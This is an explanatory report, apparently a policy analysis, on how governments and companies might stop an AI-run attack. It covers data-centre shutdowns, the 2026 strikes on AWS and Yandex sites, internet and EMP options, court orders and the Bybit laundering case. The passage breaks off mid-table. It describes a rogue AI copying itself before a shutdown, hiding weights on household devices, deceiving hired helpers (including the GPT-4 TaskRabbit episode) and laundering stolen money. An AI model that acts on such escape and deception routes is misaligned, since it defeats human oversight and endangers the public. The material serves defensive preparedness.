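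A dispersed AI depends on many owners, most of whom wouldn't know they were hosting it. No single owner could end the attack by switching off their machine. But ordinary home computers are poorly suited to running a large model. Spider's Web notes that a gaming computer usually has 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory and a graphics card with less than 20 gigabytes. Even the 298-gigabyte version of Large 4 would have to be split across more than a dozen of them, which would pass data over household connections for every token. Working copies would more probably run on rented or hijacked servers, where administrators might notice unexplained traffic and heavy use.

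Gruetzemacher suggests another use for household devices. An AI that expected a shutdown could split its weights among them and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program found signs that the authorities were relaxing emergency measures, it would restart the model across the same devices. He concedes that this might require too much computation and cause too much delay. He also describes a swarm of fairly weak agents on consumer devices and cloud servers that would be hard to eradicate as a whole. Smaller models that fit on a laptop would make this easier, though each copy would be less capable.

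If a state directs the AI, its government can guard the building, give it priority for electricity, pay its bills and send a repair crew. That removes most of the weaknesses in the table, but the government can't produce chips at will. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Such a gap would seriously hinder training the best models but would matter much less for running an attack, since a small fraction of Colossus 2 could support thousands of copies of the AI.

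### What still takes human hands

Computers at a large site fail constantly. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and it traced about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software detected most of the problems and restarted the work, so staff had to intervene substantially only three times. But software can't replace a burnt-out component, so a site without technicians would gradually lose machines.

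A small copy could last much longer. At Meta's rate, a server with eight chips would have a hardware interruption about once a year, and a restart would fix some of those. The comparison is crude because training strains equipment differently from other uses, but it suggests that a few hundred scattered servers could keep running for months without repairs.

Making new chips is much harder to do without people. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Specialised firms in several countries supply the chemicals, optics and gases, and a chip then spends about three months in the factory. Much of the factory work is already automated, but people install and repair the machines and keep the suppliers running. An AI that took over a chip factory by hacking it would still depend on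 these people.

General-purpose robots could change this. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) judged that many problems remained in making AI models that can control robots across a wide range of tasks, but they thought it plausible that a generally capable robot could appear in the near future. They also quoted another research group's view that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looked "increasingly feasible".

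Millions of robots are already in use, counting driverless vehicles, drones and household machines, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that a hostile software update could turn them against people. That danger is real, but today's robots would give an AI more ways to do damage than to keep itself running. An AI could crash a hijacked delivery drone into a substation, for example, but couldn't use it to rewire one.

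If robots took over maintenance, people would lose some of their advantage in two ways. The AI would need fewer human technicians, and there might be too few trained people to restore water and power after an attack. Vermeer and colleagues raise the second problem and recommend building robots for specific jobs so that a hijacker gains less from each one.

### What RAND thought an AI would need

In a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this against nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

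Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Extinction through pathogens or industrial gases seems possible in principle. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI could have them produced without governments noticing.

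By either route, an AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while concealing what it was doing, and keep operating after nobody was left to support it. The team concluded that an AI that didn't do all four would fail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also counts the ability to function without human maintainers as part of what makes an AI an existential threat.

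An attacker can do terrible harm without meeting this very high bar. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. An AI attacking power stations would need its machines to last only until the damage was done, which might take a few weeks.

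### Will the dependence last?

Some researchers see an AI's need for people as a lasting restraint. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself, and compares this to murder-suicide. An AI that wants long-term power has a strong reason to keep chip factories running and staffed. But that reason would not restrain an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or one that miscalculates.

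The opposing view is that an AI can act in the physical world without waiting for robots, by hiring or deceiving people. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. However, the testers had set up much of the exercise, and the job was trivial.

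Human criminals have gone further with the same method. North Korean computer workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, which posted laptops to addresses in the United States. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept dozens of these laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the country. The scheme deceived more than 300 companies and brought in about $17 million. An AI with money could presumably hire someone similarly to plug in servers, and the person might never learn who the employer was.

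The scheme also shows the risk of relying on helpers. Investigators found the laptops by searching Chapman's house, and a court sent her to prison in 2025. Each person an AI recruits can talk, make mistakes, steal from it or lead the police to the machines. A few helpers are easy to replace, but a chip factory needs thousands of people to build and supply it. They would be very hard to deceive for long, unless they were doing their normal jobs for a customer that looked legitimate.

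The dependence on people therefore seems likely to weaken first for storage, hosting and simple repairs, and last for making chips. But the needs that would last longest are also those whose loss would take longest to affect the AI. Installed chips can work for years, so halting chip production would hardly affect an attack that lasts a month. In that month, defenders would have to rely on cutting off things whose loss takes effect quickly, chiefly electricity, cooling, network links and the machines themselves. An AI that had prepared before it was discovered might have substitutes for some of those.

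## Can physical force stop an AI-run attack?

Physical force can stop any copy of an AI that people can find and reach, because no computer runs without power. Someone can stop a single copy by switching off its computer. To stop thousands of copies, people have proposed shutting down the internet or setting off nuclear weapons in space, but either would also harm hospitals, banks and the engineers fighting the attack.

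### Switching off a machine or a site

Sometimes the defenders can disconnect the target instead of the attacker. In December 2015, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, restored power within about six hours, and ran parts of the network manually for months afterwards. The engineers in the power-station example could do the same if their plants still had manual controls and enough people who knew how to use them. This would work against all three kinds of attacker because it doesn't depend on where the attacking computers are. But it protects only one plant at a time, and the AI could still attack something else.

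Switching off the attacker's computers would do more, and staff can do it at the building's breakers. Cutting off the grid supply is slower, because the site's generators take over. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, but operators of large data centres often leave it out because an accidental press can cause an expensive outage.

Getting into the building may also take time. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled the engineers' remote tools, and the company later said that physical security at its own sites had slowed the people it sent to make repairs.

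Defenders should probably cut the network links before the power, or at the same moment, so that the AI can't copy itself elsewhere. The compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 model takes up about 610 gigabytes, or 4,880 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a server, sending it would take:

4,880 ÷ 10 = 488 seconds, or about 8 minutes

Uploading the AI over a household connection at 100 megabits a second would take about 13.5 hours. A well-connected site could send it much faster, so staff who spend half an hour arguing about whether to shut the site down may be too late, though the AI would also need suitable hardware at the other end.

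The harm to bystanders depends on who else uses the data centre. A site that trains one company's models can be shut down without much harm to anyone else, while a shared site may hold hospital records and payment systems. Disconnecting many sites at once can also disrupt the electricity grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own backup supplies at once. Demand fell by some 1,500 megawatts, and the grid's operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. A utility that wanted to cut power to several huge sites would do better to disconnect them in stages.

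Blacking out a whole region is a much worse option. When the grid failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, homes, trains and traffic lights lost power immediately and several people died, but most data centres kept running on their generators. Defenders who tried to cut off an AI's power this way would harm the public hours or days before they affected the AI.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

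If a data centre is abroad and its owner won't switch it off, the defender may consider bombing it. Until 2026, nobody knew much about what that would achieve. On 1 March, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, nobody had used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure before. AWS reported structural damage and power loss, and Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

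AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes disabled two of them. About 60 services failed across the area on the first day, according to 404 Media.

Repairs have taken far longer than the company first hoped. At the end of April it expected them to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, taking that whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.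 It was still working on the other two UAE zones. More than seven months after the first strikes, neither region was fully back, and AWS had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

The customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. After the first strike, AWS told customers in Bahrain to move, and most had done so before the second zone failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Most customers in the UAE also restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS has given no percentages. EnterpriseAM, a news site and AWS customer, came back within days by moving to another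 AWS region and restoring missing data from its own office. Some companies had a harder choice, because laws on where data may be stored can forbid backups abroad, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out.

Most of the known harm fell on people with no part in the war. The ride-hailing company Careem, the food-delivery company Talabat, a share-trading app and two payment firms had outages or slow service, and some banking operations failed.

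The effect on military AI is much less clear. The American military's Maven system, which uses AI to help find targets, runs on AWS, although not necessarily at the sites Iran hit. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that they wanted to find out how the data centres supported enemy forces. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these buildings for military work. No published account seems to show that a military AI system stopped working. An army would have reason to hide such a failure, but it could also have avoided one by moving its work to another region, as the civilian customers did.

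### The strikes on Russian data centres

Ukraine's strikes in October 2026 are a closer parallel to an attack on an AI because they hit buildings that held AI hardware. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres for about a month, and President Zelensky called Ukraine's strikes a "tit-for-tat response", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Between 8 and 11 October, drones struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest search and technology company. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of the three shut down completely. Ukraine then hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and another that served the social network VKontakte.

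Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, two of which were in the first building hit. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought smoke had probably got into all three through cooling systems that draw in outside air. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips to take years. But on 26 October Yandex announced that the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but if it was telling the truth, the strikes interrupted its AI training without destroying the equipment.

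Many of Yandex's services also came back sooner than predicted. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cited experts who expected recovery to take months or years. But Yandex says it restored most of its critical cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres in Russia, according to *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. By early December it had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). About 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

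Nine people were injured in the first two attacks. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that users complained they could not reach their money, and that services diabetics use to monitor their blood sugar had problems. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which were not at war, couldn't order taxis or food through Yandex. Báo Quảng Ninh reports that some Russian commercial courts cancelled or postponed hearings because they couldn't open their databases.

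Meduza also reports a claim by cybersecurity experts that traffic from Russian bots fell to 49 per cent of its usual level after the strikes. This is almost the only evidence so far that bombing data centres can reduce hostile automated activity. It is weak, because the claim comes from a social media post and the bots may have been simple programs that soon came back elsewhere.

These campaigns suggest that a strike immediately disables whatever is in the building, but permanently destroys only what exists nowhere else. Customers recovered by keeping backups and moving to other machines. An AI could do the same, and might do it faster than a company, especially if it saw the strike coming. But a large AI operation needs specialised chips, which are harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers. A strike would therefore be more likely to shrink an AI's operation than to eliminate the AI.

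A smaller physical attack might be enough for the engineers at the power stations. If bombing one site removed nine-tenths of the copies for two weeks, the engineers could use the time to clear the intruder out of their control systems and switch to manual operation. They would gain little if the remaining tenth could still break into plants faster than the engineers could repair them.

### Shutting down the internet

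Bombing building by building won't work if the copies are in thousands of places. In his RAND paper, Vermeer considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe. He left out air strikes because a brief look suggested that they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. One option was to shut down the internet so that the copies could no longer multiply or coordinate, and he examined three ways of doing it.

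The internet is made up of many separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using a routing system called the Border Gateway Protocol. If all the large companies that own the internet's backbone withdrew these announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government did something similar on a national scale in January 2011, when it ordered the country's internet providers to go offline during mass protests. Almost all of Egypt lost its connection within about an hour, and the shutdown lasted five days.

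The American government couldn't order all the world's backbone companies to withdraw their routes. Vermeer expects that most of these companies are outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it. Revoking the digital certificates that prove a network's announcements are genuine could also make other networks reject those announcements, but few networks check certificates in the way this would require. Even a successful shutdown might not last, because a capable AI could set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

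**The domain name system** is the directory that turns a name, such as a website's address, into the number that computers use to find it. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Shutting down the root servers is therefore the easiest option politically, but the operators would also have to shut down almost 2,000 copies around the world.

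This measure would take effect slowly because other computers store recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI could use that time to save the numeric addresses it needed, if it didn't already have them. It wouldn't need names, which people use because numbers are hard to remember. The measure could therefore cut off most of the public while barely hindering the attacker.

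**Physical disconnection.** Networks connect to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer thinks they couldn't all be disconnected in time to be useful, because that would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government.

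Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. According to one 2016 estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would still carry some traffic. Slower links would hinder an AI that was still spreading, as the earlier copying times show. They would matter much less if the AI already had copies in every country, because a command to open a circuit breaker uses almost no bandwidth.

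None of these methods would remove the AI from any machine. People would still have to find and erase the copies, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, emergency services, traffic control and parts of the power grid could fail. Vermeer expects massive economic damage and serious harm to people if a shutdown came without preparation.

A smaller shutdown may be more useful. A country that cut its foreign links could keep its domestic internet and stop new copies of the AI from arriving while it searched its own networks. It would lose foreign trade and many cloud services, and it would gain little if copies were already inside.

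### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics far below. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and crippled several satellites.

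The fastest part of the pulse does the most direct damage to electronics, because it creates sudden voltages in wires and antennas. Near its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

That could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to about a tenth, and the voltage in the same conductor to about 50 volts. Concrete and brick also give some protection, and many devices have built-in safeguards against static electricity. Long cables pick up far more energy than short ones, so the power grid might be damaged more than the servers.

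A single detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is weak over most of that area. By Vermeer's estimate, it exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. He then supposes, as an extreme case, that the AI's machines are spread over a tenth of the Earth's land, which covers about 150 million square kilometres in all:

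150,000,000 × 0.1 = 15,000,000 square kilometres

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The real number would be higher, because round patches can't cover an area without overlapping. Fewer detonations would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough or the machines were closer together; if they occupied 1 per cent of the land, the same calculation would give 15. Covering the mainland United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long recovery would take. An AI that survived the first few could use the intervals to prepare.

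Vermeer argues that the option would make sense only if four conditions held:

- The pulse would have to disable enough of the electronics that the AI depends on. Nobody can be sure of this without setting off a weapon over a modern city.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads, and missiles that could deliver them to the right places.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than people's ability to survive and fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, people might wreck their own power and communications for nothing.
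- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

He doubts that all four could hold, particularly for a worldwide attack. A pulse also has a problem that better weapons wouldn't solve. If the defenders know where the AI's computers are, they can cut the power or bomb the buildings with much less harm to everyone else. If they don't know, they have to cover huge areas, including their own cities, and could still miss a copy on an unplugged disk. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which a pulse would be the best choice.

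Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find its copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, though they are still speculative. They would also move the contest back into the digital domain, where people are losing, and an AI strong enough to win there might itself escape control. The hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

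### What could disable each attacker?

A **hosted AI** is the easiest to disable. Cutting the network links and then the power at its operator's site would stop it, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. If the operator cooperates, it loses the use of one site, and anyone who shares the building faces some disruption. If the operator refuses, the local government can send in police and engineers. An air strike would make sense only if that government also refused and the attack was doing grave harm, because a strike could kill the people inside and cut off customers in several countries, as the strikes in the Gulf did.

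In a **state-directed AI attack**, the defender usually can't get to the computers to switch them off. Air strikes could disable a large part of the operation for days or weeks, perhaps months if they destroyed scarce chips. They probably couldn't end it, since the government could use its remaining capacity or rent more abroad. They would also kill and injure workers, disrupt civilian services and very probably start a war. A defender already at war might accept those consequences, but one that had lost only some electricity would have to consider whether striking would make things worse.

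No physical measure seems likely to disable an AI once it has enough copies in enough countries. While most of its copies are still in a few rented or hijacked server rooms, the owners could shut those rooms down with modest disruption to their other customers. Later, defenders could slow the AI by isolating national networks and taking machines offline in groups to clean them, but this would be expensive and would have to continue for a long time. A global internet shutdown would do far more damage to the public and still leave the copies in place, and an electromagnetic pulse could kill more people than the attack.

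The measures with the widest reach are the least precise, so the harm to bystanders grows as defenders know less about where the AI is. This gives defenders a strong reason to act while the AI is at only a few sites, even though they will have less proof at that stage that the danger is serious.

### Building an off switch in advance

Many of these obstacles come from having to improvise. Vermeer limited his analysis to actions that one country could take at short notice, and he concludes that governments and companies could use faster and more local measures if they had planned together beforehand. He adds that physically disconnecting the internet would be more feasible if its owners rebuilt parts of it for that purpose. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by his RAND colleagues Somani, Friedman and others (2025), discusses such preparation.

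Some of the preparation would be cheap. Data centres could install manual breakers that software cannot override, and staff could practise using them. Utilities could agree in advance on who may order a disconnection and how to carry it out without destabilising the grid. Officials and engineers would need radios or phone lines that don't depend on the internet, because the attacker might be reading their online messages or the disconnection might have cut off their own internet access.

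Legislators have tried to require some of this. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The rule would have helped with a hosted AI but not with a dispersed one.

Researchers have also suggested designing AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. Authorities could then disable an AI's hardware by not renewing the licences, even if they did not know where copies of the AI were running. But it would take years to replace the chips already in use, a skilled attacker might learn to forge the licences, and an AI could still run slowly on ordinary processors. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, have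 proposed an international "off switch", in which governments would gather the most powerful chips in monitored data centres and create the legal authority to shut them down.

An off switch is also a target, because whoever controlled the licences or the disconnection system could turn off another country's economy. An AI that broke into the system could do the same or lock the defenders out. Egypt's shutdown shows that governments may use such powers against their own citizens. A switch that works only by hand at each site is harder to misuse on a large scale but slower to use in an emergency.

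Data-centre owners now have a reason to make their sites harder to shut down physically. After the 2026 strikes, the UAE began to consider spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM, and officials have hinted at building underground. Ukraine is already moving digital infrastructure below ground. These precautions protect hospital and banking systems against drones, but would also protect an AI running on the same machines. Governments could offset this by requiring manual breakers and a known chain of command at every new site, which would be much easier to arrange before construction than during an attack.

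## Can legal and economic measures stop an AI-run attack?

A court order may make a reluctant company pull a manual breaker, but no court can address that order to the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI is property under current law. It can't own money, sue or make an enforceable contract, and a judge can't fine or imprison it. Legal and economic measures therefore have to work through the people and companies the AI depends on.

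### Orders to the operator

A court can act quickly against an operator within its jurisdiction. When waiting would cause irreparable harm, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side or first deciding who is liable. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

A cooperative company can obey an order almost as fast. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By the next day, Anthropic had shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records.

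The legal basis was weaker than the speed suggests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department relied on rules about foreign military intelligence that name particular countries, including China and Russia. Using them to require a licence for every foreigner in the world had no precedent. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

The order also did less than an emergency would require. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. It cut off people's access to the models, but a hosted AI attacking power stations doesn't need customers to keep running. To stop the machines, a government would need an explicit shutdown order and clear legal authority to issue it.

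Liability is much slower, because a lawsuit over an AI-run attack could take years, but the prospect of one gives companies a reason to install shutdown controls beforehand. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that when an AI acts beyond its intended limits, the organisation that developed or deployed it may be liable, for instance under product safety, privacy or contract law. It cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 supposedly isolated AI agents took part.

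Liability could also make an attack harder to stop. A company that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to admit that it has lost control, and miss the few minutes in which a shutdown would work. The Legal 500 recommends shutdown controls that managers have approved in advance, which would at least let engineers act without consulting lawyers first. The threat of damages also deters less once the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

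### Orders to hosts and suppliers

Courts can also act against an unidentified customer. In October 2020 Microsoft sued the unknown criminals behind Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers, and a federal court in Virginia allowed the company to have their servers disconnected. Microsoft reported that within about a week, it and its partners had disabled 120 of 128 servers, including nearly all the replacements the criminals had tried to add. Trickbot still recovered and continued operating until early 2022.

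An AI acting for nobody would raise a new problem, because even an unnamed defendant has to be a person or an organisation. American law partly addresses this by letting prosecutors bring a forfeiture case against property itself, as they did in 2020 in *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*, over money stolen by North Korean hackers. They could presumably bring a similar case against an AI's wallet.

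Cloud companies might refuse to serve an AI if they knew who their customers were. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, roughly as banks do, and report large AI training runs by foreigners. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. The June 2026 order has raised a similar question about identity checks for AI companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

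With good records, a provider could close a suspicious account in minutes. But an identity check establishes only that a real person opened the account. The North Korean computer workers passed such checks with false identities, and an AI that hijacks an existing account doesn't have to pass one. Linking every account to a person would give investigators someone to question, but even an honest customer might not know which of their agents had misbehaved. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of opening in January 2026. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that only about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of almost ninety agents each.

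Export controls on chips take effect too late to stop an attack in progress. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions don't switch off chips that a buyer already has. Smugglers have evaded the controls, and Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries. The controls can limit how many copies of an AI a hostile government runs in a few years. They do little against an AI that hijacks servers, because it uses chips that somebody else bought legally.

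Criminal penalties for human helpers are also slow. The North Korean scheme that Christina Chapman took part in ran for about three years before investigators searched her house. The law also generally punishes only people who knew they were helping with a crime, so a technician who installs servers for what looks like an ordinary company commits no crime. Rewards might work faster, since a government can announce one in a day. The US State Department already offers up to $10 million for information on foreign-government hackers who attack critical infrastructure. If an AI paid its helpers well, a government could outbid it and add immunity from prosecution, which the AI can't offer.

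### The Bybit theft

A bank can freeze an attacker's money very quickly. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, and an AI would probably prefer it because anyone can create a wallet without showing a passport.

In February 2025 hackers stole 410,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They first won the trust of Bybit workers, according to a Chainalysis report described in Fortune (2025). The FBI soon blamed North Korea.

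The defenders had unusual advantages. Every transfer of ether appears on a public ledger, so investigators could trace the money, and much of the industry wanted to help. Bybit worked with Tether, Circle and others to freeze more than $40 million in a single day, according to CryptoNewz's *Chainalysis Links Bybit’s $1.46 Billion Loss to North Korean Hackers*. Tether and Circle issue digital dollars and can freeze them. Chainflip, a trading service, announced an emergency software upgrade to block the stolen coins.

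Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, then published running totals, which ForkLog and Digital Money Box's *Bybit* reported. "Gone dark" means investigators had lost the trail.

| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The share of stolen funds that investigators could no longer trace fell in March, presumably because they picked up some trails again, and then rose. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* later put it at over 60 per cent, or more than $868 million. The latest totals, in a Bybit release carried by AAP, are about $48.4 million recovered and $30.5 million frozen. Together these make up a little over 5 per cent of the theft, and Bybit had frozen about half that amount in one day.

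On 20 March investigators could trace 89 per cent of the stolen money but had frozen less than 4 per cent. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can block them, so the defenders had to wait for the coins to reach a company that was able and willing to freeze them. The thieves mostly avoided such companies. By 4 March they had converted 83 per cent of the ether into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets.

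Much of the trading went through decentralised exchanges, programs that swap one currency for another without checking the user's identity. Allium's *Tracing the Bybit Hack* found that about $386 million passed through services that automatically split a trade among several such exchanges. The thieves also used bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, and mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from. After using mixers, they turned to individual sellers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

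Governments acted more slowly than the thieves. German police closed eXch, one of the exchanges involved, about two months after the theft, and German and Swiss authorities shut down the mixer Cryptomixer.io about nine months after it. The thieves laundered more than $1 billion within the first six months, according to an estimate by the analysis firm Elliptic reported in Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*.

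In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, another mixer the thieves used. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the sanctions law didn't cover the mixer's unchangeable programs because they were nobody's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, while the Bybit money was still moving. An AI that no one owns or controls might raise a similar question about what the sanctions law covers.

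Bybit had also promised up to 10 per cent of any recovered money to whoever helped retrieve it. In the first month it received 5,012 reports, of which 63 were valid, and it paid $2.2 million to 12 people, according to Digital Money Box. The reward helped a little, but it could not make up for the lack of anyone able to freeze the money.

The industry has not closed these routes since. In April 2026, hackers who had stolen roughly $300 million from a service called Kelp DAO began sending money through platforms including THORChain, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). The Bybit thieves had also used THORChain.

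### If the thief were an AI

Most of these methods would suit an AI. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson imagined "an entire room of people" working for North Korea with automated tools, in CryptoNewz's *North Korean Hackers Already Laundered $300M from Record $1.5B Bybit Heist*. An AI could do without the room. It could also live on much less than North Korea took. At the price of $270,000 a day given earlier for 100,000 copies, a tenth of the Bybit money would last:

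$150,000,000 ÷ $270,000 = about 556 days, or 18 months

(That excludes the charge for text the copies read.) Freezing 5 per cent of a theft this size would make almost no difference to such an AI.

An AI thief would be worse off than North Korea in other ways. North Korea can leave stolen coins alone for years until investigators lose interest, and it has a territory where no foreign police can arrest its staff. An AI that rents computers must pay bills every month, so it has to spend the money while people are watching. When investigators trace a payment to a hosting company, they also learn where a copy of the AI may be running. Against a dispersed AI, tracing the money might therefore be more useful than freezing it. On 20 March 2025, investigators could still trace most of the money stolen from Bybit.

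None of this helps if the AI steals computing power directly, since there is no payment to trace.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The measures so far all take something away, but Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights. They think AIs that can plan and act about as well as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. Their aim is to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

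They start with a game between humans and a capable AI with conflicting goals. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. The numbers are invented scores, and only their order matters here.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
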